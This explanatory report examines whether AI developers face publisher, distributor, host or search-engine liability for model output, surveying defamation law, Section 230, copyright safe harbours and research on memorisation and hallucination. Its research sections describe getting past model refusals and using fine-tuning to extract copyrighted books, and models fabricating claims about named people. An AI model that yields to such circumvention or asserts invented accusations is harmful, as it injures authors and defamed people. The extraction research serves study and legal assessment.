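# Should AI developers carry publisher liability for information their models reproduce?

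## What separates a publisher from a host or a search engine?

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developer trains it on a vast collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that writing well. A chatbot running on the model can explain, translate and summarise. It can also reproduce parts of the collection, such as a news report, a song lyric or an accusation against a named person, and it sometimes produces accusations that nobody had made before.

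Newspapers carry publisher liability for what they print, which means they are legally responsible for a statement as their own, even if nobody has told them it is unlawful. Bookshops, web hosts and search engines mostly avoid this liability, although they help the same words reach readers. Courts are now deciding which treatment suits a developer, the company that trains a model, using old defamation law and statutes that predate ChatGPT.

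### Defamation and repetition

Defamation is the civil wrong of harming someone's reputation with a false statement. American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law completed in 1977 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under the Restatement, as reproduced by Yale Law Tech (2021), a claim requires a false and defamatory statement about someone, publication to a third party, fault, and either actual harm or a type of statement that requires no proof of harm.

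A defamatory statement must be one of fact, and it must tend to lower a person in the community's opinion or discourage others from dealing with them. Opinions don't qualify, and neither do true statements, however damaging, although Lyrissa Lidsky, one of two law professors drafting the next Restatement, notes in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that truth was not always a defence. The law professor Eugene Volokh explained on Lawfare that "publication" in this context means communication to a single person other than the one defamed, so a private letter is enough. Under that definition, a chatbot's answer to one user could be enough too.

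How much fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. Robert Post, Lidsky's co-drafter, traces the American rule to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court required public officials to show "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Court later extended this requirement to public figures. Private individuals usually need to show only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Other countries require different levels of fault, so publisher liability is stricter in some places than in others.

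Courts have traditionally presumed harm when defamatory words were written. Someone suing over spoken words had to prove financial loss, unless the words fell into one of a few categories, such as an allegation of serious crime. The new Restatement draft, excerpted in The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander*, drops both the distinction between written and spoken defamation and the requirement to prove financial loss.

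Under section 578 of the 1977 Restatement, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is, in principle, liable as if they had published it first. Volokh gives an example on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Don accurately reports that Teresa has accused Paul of something, and Teresa's accusation is false. Paul can often sue Don, even if Don named Teresa as his source and mentioned Paul's denial. Some repetition is privileged, such as fair reports of court proceedings, but accurate quotation is not a general defence. For language models, this means that faithful reproduction (output that accurately repeats a source's words or claims) is not a defence in itself.

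Without an exception, this rule could make bookshops and libraries liable for what they carry. Section 581 therefore treats anyone who "only delivers or transmits" what a third person has published as a distributor, liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the material is defamatory. A distributor has reason to know if it has information from which a reasonably intelligent person would draw that conclusion. It does not have to search for defamatory material.

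A federal court applied this exception to the internet in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). As the Cato Institute (2026) recounts, the court dismissed the claim because CompuServe, an early online service, had no reason to know of the statements and, like any other distributor, could not examine every publication it carried. Once someone complained, however, a service could be liable for failing to act. The Cato Institute criticizes this rule for giving services an incentive to stay ignorant of what they carried.

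The distributor exception is under revision. Post describes the 1977 version as a "notice and takedown" regime, in which a library that receives a complaint about a book must pull it or be ready to defend a lawsuit. He says the new drafts change this rule to allow for newer forms of communication. According to the American Law Institute's *Torts* project page, members approved the first tentative draft, which contains a separate section on distributors, at the 2026 annual meeting, subject to amendments. Restatements do not bind courts, though courts often follow them.

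### The four roles

Hosts store information that their users supply. Hosts and search engines arrived much later than newspapers and bookshops, and statutes largely determine their legal position. The table compares all four.

| Role | Who chose the words | When liability begins | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher (a newspaper, an author) | The publisher, including any words it decided to quote | At publication, if the publisher was at fault to the degree the law requires | Truth or privilege defeats the claim; a later correction may reduce damages but does not undo the publication |
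| Distributor (a bookshop, a library) | An author or publisher elsewhere | When the distributor knows, or has reason to know, that the item is defamatory | Taking the item out of circulation |
| Host (a forum, a video site) | A user | US defamation law: not at all, for the user's words. US copyright and EU law: protection can lapse once the host knows of the unlawful item | Prompt removal, which preserves the protection |
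| Search engine | The authors of the listed pages; the engine picks the order and the extract | US defamation law: not at all, for the pages' words. US copyright law: protection can lapse on knowledge or notice. EU law: no exemption specific to search engines, so it depends on the case | Removing the link, while the page itself stays online |

Publisher, host and search engine are roles a company plays in relation to particular words, and one company can play several. A newspaper publishes its articles and hosts its readers' comments. Google runs a search engine and, through YouTube, a host. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) uses a simpler historical division between carriers, such as phone companies, and publishers. This contrast is useful, but it leaves out bookshops, which are the model for every rule under which liability starts with a complaint.

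### Three statutory shields

In the United States the main protection is Section 230, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, which Congress enacted in 1996. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A forum is therefore protected from a defamation claim over a user's post, but the user who wrote it can be sued, as can a newspaper over its own articles. The statute's definitions also include software that can "search" or "organize" content, so search engines have the same protection as hosts.

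Section 230 also displaced the *Cubby* approach for online services. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read "publisher" to include distributors, so a host remains protected even if it ignores a complaint about a user's defamatory post. Holmes calls the case influential in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service. Whether a model's output is "another" provider's information is a separate dispute.

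Section 230 has recently become less useful to websites, at least in the western states. On 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta and TikTok therefore could not immediately appeal a trial court's refusal to apply it, and more than 3,000 lawsuits could go forward. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, argue that early dismissal was most of the law's benefit, since the cost of litigation alone can push a website into deleting lawful speech.

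Section 230 doesn't affect intellectual property law, so copyright needed its own scheme, which is section 512 of the Copyright Act, titled *Limitations on liability relating to material online* in the U.S. Code. It protects four functions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* lists as transmission, caching, storage at the direction of users, and "information location tools". The last of these covers search engines; the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, *Limitation on Liability for Information Location Tools*, gives directories, indexes and hypertext links as examples. To be protected, a service must have a policy for terminating repeat infringers, must not interfere with standard technical measures for identifying works, and must appoint an agent to receive complaints. When it receives a valid complaint, it must promptly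 remove the material or the link, a procedure that is the best-known form of notice and takedown.

A company that fails these conditions loses a defence but is not automatically liable. The Supreme Court relied on that point in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement (responsibility for someone else's copying) requires intent, which a claimant can show only if the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Sony objected that section 512 would then have little purpose. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that the Court rejected this objection because the section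 "merely creates new defenses". *Cox* concerned copying by an internet provider's customers, so it is much less helpful to a company accused of making the copy itself.

The European Union uses one conditional exemption for hosts, which covers defamation, copyright infringement and other illegal content. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services* reprints, protects a service that stores information at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge of the illegal content or acts "expeditiously" to remove it after learning of it. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough to lose protection. Article 6 only limits liability that arises under national law.

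EU courts also require a host to be neutral to qualify for the exemption. This condition comes from a recital in the e-commerce directive of 2000, the DSA's predecessor, which describes the protected activity as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature". The Court of Justice applied it on 16 July 2026 in *Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCOM) v Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), a case under the directive's own hosting article, which has nearly the same wording as Article 6 of the DSA. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over gambling promotions on YouTube. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2025), the advisory opinion that preceded the judgment, describes 630 videos on five channels, all from one creator who had joined YouTube's partnership programme. Google argued that it was a passive host and that the creator had merely accepted a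 standard contract. The Court held that a platform loses the exemption when it takes an active role. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, that can consist of examining a channel's theme and its most-viewed or most recent videos in order to conclude or manage the commercial agreement. If a host can lose its protection by reviewing someone else's videos in this way, a company that selects training text and shapes how a model answers will struggle to claim neutrality.

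### Where a model developer stands

A developer collects text and trains the model's weights on it. Often it also runs the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but it may instead license the model to another company or release the weights for anyone to download. Many services add retrieval, fetching documents when a user asks a question and answering from them. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) distinguishes a plain pretrained model from these arrangements. It also distinguishes extractive answers, which lift passages from a source, from generated ones. A single chatbot can answer with or without retrieval, and can both extract and generate text, within one conversation.

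AI developers don't plainly fit any of the four roles of publisher, distributor, host or search engine. A newspaper's editors choose its words, whereas nobody at the developer has read a chatbot's answer before the user does. This is a difficulty for claimants if, as in Post's view, nobody can publish a defamation without actually knowing the content of what they transmit. Marc Fuller reports in an article for the Dallas Bar Association (2026) that Lidsky has argued language models may resemble distributors more than publishers. But a bookshop sells finished books by identifiable authors and can take one off the shelf, while a model composes each answer afresh and the answer may have no identifiable author. The hosting exemption covers information that users asked the service to store, but developers choose their own training text. A chatbot with retrieval comes close to a search engine when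 it quotes a page and links to it, though Schneier and Sanders object that a system that rewrites other people's words is exercising editorial discretion, as a newspaper does. A chatbot answering from its weights alone may give no link.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was a "Very Large Online Search Engine". This category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service" because the chat interface does not necessarily search the web. The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks from January 2027, but it does not determine who is liable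 for a particular false statement.

### Three test cases

Suppose a court convicted a man of theft twenty years ago, a local paper reported it correctly, and a chatbot now repeats the report to anyone who asks about him. Because the report is true, an American defamation claim fails whether the developer is treated as a publisher, a host or a search engine. The man objects to still being associated with the conviction, and the closest existing remedy is delisting, the removal of a link from search results for a person's name.

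Suppose a blog falsely accuses a doctor of taking bribes, and a chatbot repeats the accusation accurately. The developer's liability depends almost entirely on which role the law assigns it. Under the repetition rule, a publisher is liable for the blog's falsehood. A distributor is liable only once it has reason to know the accusation is false, and an American host or search engine is not liable. The doctor can also sue the blogger, who made the claim first.

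In the remaining case, the model generates a claim about a crime that appears in no source. This is fabrication, which lawyers commonly call hallucination. For example, ChatGPT generated a response to a journalist stating that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, stood accused of fraud and embezzlement. There is no blogger to sue and no source page to correct. The distributor exception also seems not to fit, because it protects those who pass on what a third person published, and no third person published this claim.

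Copyright divides the cases differently, because it depends on how much protected wording the output contains, not on whether the output is true. A chatbot that recites the newspaper's report of the theft in full may infringe copyright even though the report is accurate. If it states the conviction in its own words, it takes only a fact, which copyright does not protect.

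## How do models come to reproduce their training data?

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and fifty tokens come to about 37 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In many chatbots this choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

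Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the weights so that the token that came next in the developer's collection of text becomes more probable. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would do this task best by memorising what follows every passage in the collection. Real models can't do that because the collection is too large, and most of what they learn is more general, such as grammar and widely repeated facts. But they do memorise some passages, which means the weights hold enough information for the model to output those passages word for word or nearly so.

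### Which passages a model memorises

Repetition in the training data has the clearest effect on what a model reproduces. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which had up to 6 billion weights, on text from their own 825-gigabyte training collection. They gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens. The models completed passages that occurred hundreds of times in the collection far more often than passages that occurred a few times. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Better guessing does not explain these results, because GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text, completed only about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were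 mostly number sequences and stock phrases.

Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, such as a news story that hundreds of websites copy or a rumour that people paste from forum to forum. Developers can cut memorisation by up to a factor of ten by deleting duplicates before training, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

Models can also reproduce text that appears in only one document. In the 2020 experiments, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to output names, phone numbers and other strings of this kind. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on its collection about 12 times, and a string can recur within a document, so the model had still been trained on these strings repeatedly. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, cites research in which word-for-word memorisation was more likely for rare sequences. A plausible reason is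 that a common phrase has many possible continuations, while an unusual name may have only one in the whole collection.

### Testing for memorisation

The standard test for extraction uses a 100-token passage from the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. If it does, they have extracted the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs, since a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. The test requires a long match because short ones can be coincidental. Any fluent writer might produce "two cups on the table", but hardly anyone would match 37 words of a novel (about 50 tokens) by accident.

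The simplest form of the test makes one attempt and always takes the most probable token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can miss memorized text. The open-weight model Pythia 12B matched a passage for 36 tokens, then ranked the correct token second, so its output diverged from the passage. With random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, or about one in six.

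A better measure is the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces a 50-token passage in full in about 60% of tries (0.99⁵⁰). At 0.9 per token, it does so in about 0.5% of tries. The chances are much lower for a passage the length of a book page.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of 50 tokens in a row (about 37 words) | Chance of 500 tokens in a row (about 370 words) |
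|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.7%, or 1 in 152 |
| 0.95 | 8%, or 1 in 13 | 1 in 137 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.5%, or 1 in 194 | effectively never |

The chance that a model reproduces a passage at least once rises with the number of tries. If one try succeeds with probability q, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For the passage with a 16.2% chance per try, 17 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success.

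Whether a model can reproduce a passage therefore depends on the number of tries, the length of the passage, how much of it the user already has and how exact the copy must be. In the GPT-Neo experiments, 33% of the test passages were extractable with a 50-token prompt and 65% with a 450-token prompt. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that models can sometimes output near-verbatim copies of works that nobody can extract verbatim. A court would have to decide what chance of reproduction is large enough to matter. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance, about a thousand people would receive the passage if a million users entered the same prompt.

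A successful extraction also needs checking, because a chatbot that repeats a sentence the user has just typed may not have memorised it. Litigants now often cite extraction experiments, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out formal conditions for valid evidence, partly to help courts assess expert testimony.

### From phone numbers to whole books

Early studies established that training data could be extracted from language models. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues selected 1,800 GPT-2 outputs that looked memorised and found that more than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. These details were already online as contact information for a software project, but the model reproduced them in an unrelated context. Three years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production)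 Language Models* (2023) reported recovering more than 10,000 distinct verbatim passages from ChatGPT for $200 in usage fees. They included paragraphs from novels and all of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

Neither result shows whether a model has memorised a particular book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that the model, given the first half, would reproduce the second half exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%.

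Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 1% chance of extraction covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with at least a 50% chance covered 43%. Starting from the book's first few words, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Coverage stayed below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Pythia 12B, also trained on both books, had memorised less than half a percent of either.

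An average memorisation rate can hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of books, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer can therefore truthfully call memorisation rare even when its model has memorised nearly all of a claimant's book.

To check that they were measuring memorization, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after Llama was trained. In one of these books, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being extracted, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The *Harry Potter* result is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

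Open-weight models lack the safeguards of commercial chatbots, so in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 and counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% (about 3,200 words) with GPT-4.1. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. A novel published too late to be in any model's training data yielded nothing.

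These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed from model to model and each figure comes from a single run. Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request, but the researchers first had to overcome refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1. That difference could matter for liability. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text, and weaker when someone makes hundreds or thousands of attempts to get it. Cost also limits the risk that people will use chatbots to avoid buying books. The Claude run cost about $120, far more than the novel, though the Gemini run cost only $2.44.

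Models also reproduce training data when users aren't trying to extract it. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots ordinary tasks such as writing a letter or a tutorial. For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the text overlapped with snippets from the internet, far more than in human writing for the same tasks.

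### A dispute over fine-tuning

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, but this may leave the memorised text in place. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models, that is, trained them further on a small amount of text, and then tested them on 81 copyrighted books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single verbatim stretches of more than 460 words. The fine-tuning data did not contain these books, so any memorised text must have come from the original training.

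Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book studies above, accepts that the long stretches are genuine but rejects the 85–90% figure. That figure counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 answers for each excerpt, and the prompts gave away names and wording from the passages. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reports coverage of 20–51% although no answer matched a stretch of more than 20 words from its excerpt. Cooper also objects that the researchers did not run the whole procedure on books too new for the models to have seen. Liu and colleagues report two other controls in which chance matches were well below their results, but these compare the books with unrelated material, so they do not show whether the prompts gave words away.

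Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of the criticism. When they fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, 77% of the covered words belonged to matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% to matches of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, the longer matches made up roughly 3% of the books' text. Some books were far above that average. In GPT-4o's answers, matches of 50 words or more covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning can expose memorised text, but weak evidence that models have memorised most of a typical book. Responsibility is also harder to assign because a developer's customer may do the fine-tuning.

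### Facts about named people

A person who objects to an accusation cares about the claim, however the model phrases it. Staufer tested whether models associate facts with particular people, using 200 individuals from the public database Wikidata, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. The facts were occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship and sex or gender. Staufer phrased each fact in 11 ways and checked whether the model assigned the true answer a higher probability than 100 false ones, after correcting for what it would predict from a similar name.

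With Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the average success rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. These rates are higher when the model succeeds consistently across the different phrasings. If one successful phrasing is enough, the rate for well-known people rises above 80%. Staufer suggests that this more lenient count may suit European data-protection law better, because the legal test is whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably likely means.

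The experiment shows that models can connect facts with people who are not famous, although ranking a true answer first in a list is easier than producing it unprompted in conversation, and basic biographical facts are less sensitive than a criminal record. Next-token training does not separate true claims from false ones, so a model could learn the blog's bribery accusation against the doctor in the same way as the doctor's birthplace.

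### Reproduction through retrieval

A chatbot with retrieval can repeat a text that its model never memorised. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the service fetches documents, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to base its answer on them. The model then copies or paraphrases text from the prompt, much as it would if the user had pasted in the article.

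This difference matters when a source changes. If the newspaper deletes its report of the old theft conviction, the service can no longer fetch that page, although copies may survive elsewhere. Deleting the page does not affect a model's weights, which are harder to change, so a model that memorised the report can go on repeating it.

A link beside a chatbot's answer does not prove that the answer came from the linked page. Sadeddine and colleagues note that chatbots may cite a page that merely quotes the original, attribute invented claims to a real source, or invent the source.

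### Why models fabricate

Fabrication comes from the same prediction process. When the weights contain no reliable answer, the model still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and produces a plausible sentence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year for his dissertation, and none was correct.

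Kalai and colleagues trace some of the errors models generate to the first stage of training. They compare generating true statements with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into true and false. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task, minus two terms that are usually small. A model can learn to sort well when facts follow a pattern, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only remember them or guess, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

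This implies, as a rule of thumb, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning draws on a statistical method that uses the number of items seen once to estimate how many were never seen. The rule suggests that models are particularly likely to make false claims about people who are rarely written about, because the training text contains few facts about them and many false claims would be plausible.

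Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most of the usual tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a developer that optimises for these tests will tend to produce a model that guesses.

Models can also make errors about facts they have learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that many errors persisted even when the model could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts, because it combined those facts wrongly. A model could, for example, say that the journalist who reported on a trial was the person convicted.

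### Why nobody may be able to tell which occurred

Suppose a chatbot states that the doctor took bribes. It may have learned the accusation from the blog during training, found the blog a moment ago, or made the accusation up. The sentence could be identical in all three cases, so the user can't tell from it which one happened, and a link, if there is one, may not support the claim. A long, detailed passage can also look memorized when it isn't. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote scenes with the novel's characters, setting and events, but none of the text qualified as extraction, which a reader could find out only by checking the book.

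The developer knows more, at least in principle, because it can search the training text. Searching works best for long verbatim passages. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemini sometimes withheld an answer and named the book it had begun to recite. A paraphrased accusation is much harder to trace, because there is no exact string to look for and, as Staufer notes, the weights contain no direct links to the training documents. If a search finds nothing, the model may have fabricated the claim, or the search may have missed a source that worded it differently.

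A match between a model's output and a book can also mislead, because the model may have learned the text elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced a few passages, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. Coates quotes these lines, but they also appear all over the internet, so the model had probably learned them outside his book.

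Different companies may also hold the necessary records. A company that runs a chatbot can log which pages the chatbot fetched for an answer, but the log does not show whether the answer came from those pages or from the model's weights. If the company licensed the model, it may not have access to the training text. The developer of an open-weight model has that text but does not see the questions or answers when other people run the model on their own computers.

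## Does Section 230 protect a model developer?

Under Section 230, a company's liability for an online statement depends on who supplied it, which is often hard to establish for a chatbot's answer. The law protects a defendant only if the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from "another information content provider".

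Most chatbot companies provide an "interactive computer service" under Section 230, because the definition covers any system that gives multiple users access to a computer server. A developer that only publishes a model's weights might fall outside the definition, since people can run the model on their own machines.

Defamation claims always treat the defendant as a publisher, because publication is part of the wrong. Other claims may not. Many people suing over chatbots allege dangerous design or carelessness, and Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that courts have handled these suits under ordinary tort law without discussing Section 230. Someone whose real complaint is a false statement can't easily avoid Section 230 this way, because courts consider which duty the defendant allegedly broke, whatever the claim is called.

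In a defamation case, then, the dispute is mostly about whether someone else provided the information. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating a statement counts as its provider, so one statement can have several providers. A user who asks a leading question may be one, but the developer still loses its protection if it is also a provider.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

Read literally, "in part" could cover a website that lets users choose a font. Courts therefore ask whether the defendant contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for shared housing. According to *Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026), the site made users disclose legally protected characteristics through a drop-down menu before they could use it. The Ninth Circuit held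 that this made the company an active participant in creating discriminatory content. The company kept its immunity for an open comments box, where users wrote what they liked. Losing immunity for the other content did not make the company liable, because the same court held in 2012 that the housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

The 2008 opinion gives an example that applies well to language models. A website operator who shortens a user's message or corrects its spelling keeps Section 230 protection, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit creates the libel.

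Offering a neutral tool, which treats lawful and unlawful material alike, is not a material contribution. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) gives two examples from 2019. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, the Ninth Circuit protected a social network's group recommendations and notifications, and in *Force v. Facebook*, the Second Circuit protected algorithms that suggested Hamas content to users. Courts disagree about highly personalised feeds. The Third Circuit denied TikTok immunity in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after its algorithm showed a child a "Blackout Challenge" video, while a New York appeals court took the opposite view of recommendation algorithms in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025). All these cases are about choosing among users' posts, whereas a language model writes new text.

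*Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025) involved conduct closer to what a chatbot does when asked about a named person. The plaintiffs alleged that LiveRamp, a data company, had tracked people's activities and compiled the results into profiles for sale. According to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, a federal court in California treated LiveRamp as the information content provider of the profiles because it was at least partly responsible for creating them. A developer whose chatbot assembles a biography from scattered pages could face the same reasoning. Goldman thinks the statute provides no basis for the ruling's premise that a company loses immunity by "shaping" content.

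### A ruling on AI-written advertisements

On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California ruled in two lawsuits against Meta. In both, victims of "pump-and-dump" schemes blamed advertisements on Meta's platforms. In these schemes, fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings.

Seeborg reached opposite results on the same day in two cases about the same kind of fraud. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims argued that Meta had helped develop the advertisements by amplifying them. Seeborg dismissed the case because Meta's targeting tools were "content neutral on their own", as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* reports. The difference in *Bouck v. Meta* was that the victims alleged Meta's generative AI had produced text and images for the advertisements. Seeborg refused to dismiss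 that case under Section 230. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, quotes his conclusion that "literally generating" the material was a degree of participation the statute does not protect.

*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. Seeborg ruled on allegations rather than evidence, and other courts need not follow him. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call it unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit to treat an AI tool's output as "the creation of Meta" when an advertiser used the tool. They argue that he could have reached the same result on the narrower ground of material contribution. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a June 2026 post on Goldman's blog, reports that the court later dismissed the victims' case because federal securities law overrode their claims.

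A platform does not lose immunity just by using AI. Crowell & Moring also describe *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same federal court let X keep its immunity even though X used AI to moderate posts. Moderation software acts on words a user has already written, whereas Meta's tools allegedly supplied some of the words.

### The argument against immunity

The argument against immunity is that the developer's model composes the sentence, so the developer is at least partly responsible for creating it. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who wrote Section 230 with the Democrat Ron Wyden, accepts this reasoning. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes his 2023 statement that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Wyden took the same position that year. Their views are informative but carry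 little legal weight, because Congress voted on the text of the law, not on what Cox and Wyden said about chatbots 27 years later.

Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, and that such content goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. The remark is not binding, because he offered it as an assumption while questioning a lawyer and the Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

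When Section 230 protects a forum, a person harmed by a post can still sue whoever wrote it. Volokh has pointed out that if the law protected a developer whose model had invented an accusation, the victim would have no recourse "against anyone". The chatbot itself is a poor candidate for the other information content provider, because the statute defines a provider as a "person or entity" and a victim cannot collect damages from a model. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, also rejects the idea. She told Brown that chatbots are tightly controlled systems whose output expresses their developers' editorial framing, so the developers are at least partial creators.

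Volokh's point is much weaker when a model accurately repeats a source. If a chatbot repeats a blog's accusation, the blogger remains liable for it, just as the author of a forum post does.

### The argument for immunity

Defenders of immunity reply that a developer writes neither the training text nor the user's question, and that the answer derives from both. *Beyond the Search Bar* (Gray and Block, 2024) describes chatbots as "quasi search engines" that synthesise existing material. Section 230 partly supports this comparison, because the software it covers includes tools that "digest", "reorganize" or "translate" content, and a summary is arguably a digest. But meeting this definition only makes a company eligible for the defence. Roommates.com was eligible and still lost its protection for the questions it had written itself.

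Search engines are the better analogy. In *Byrd v. Google* (2025), an Illinois court held that Google was not the publisher of articles that appeared in searches for the plaintiff. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) went further, because the harm there came from how Google had cut the text. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a snippet, the short extract shown under a search result, in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before his name. He had never been involved in such a case. The snippet had run together two consecutive entries in a list of Texas court decisions, the second of which was his own unrelated lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because its automated editing had not materially contributed to the allegedly defamatory content.

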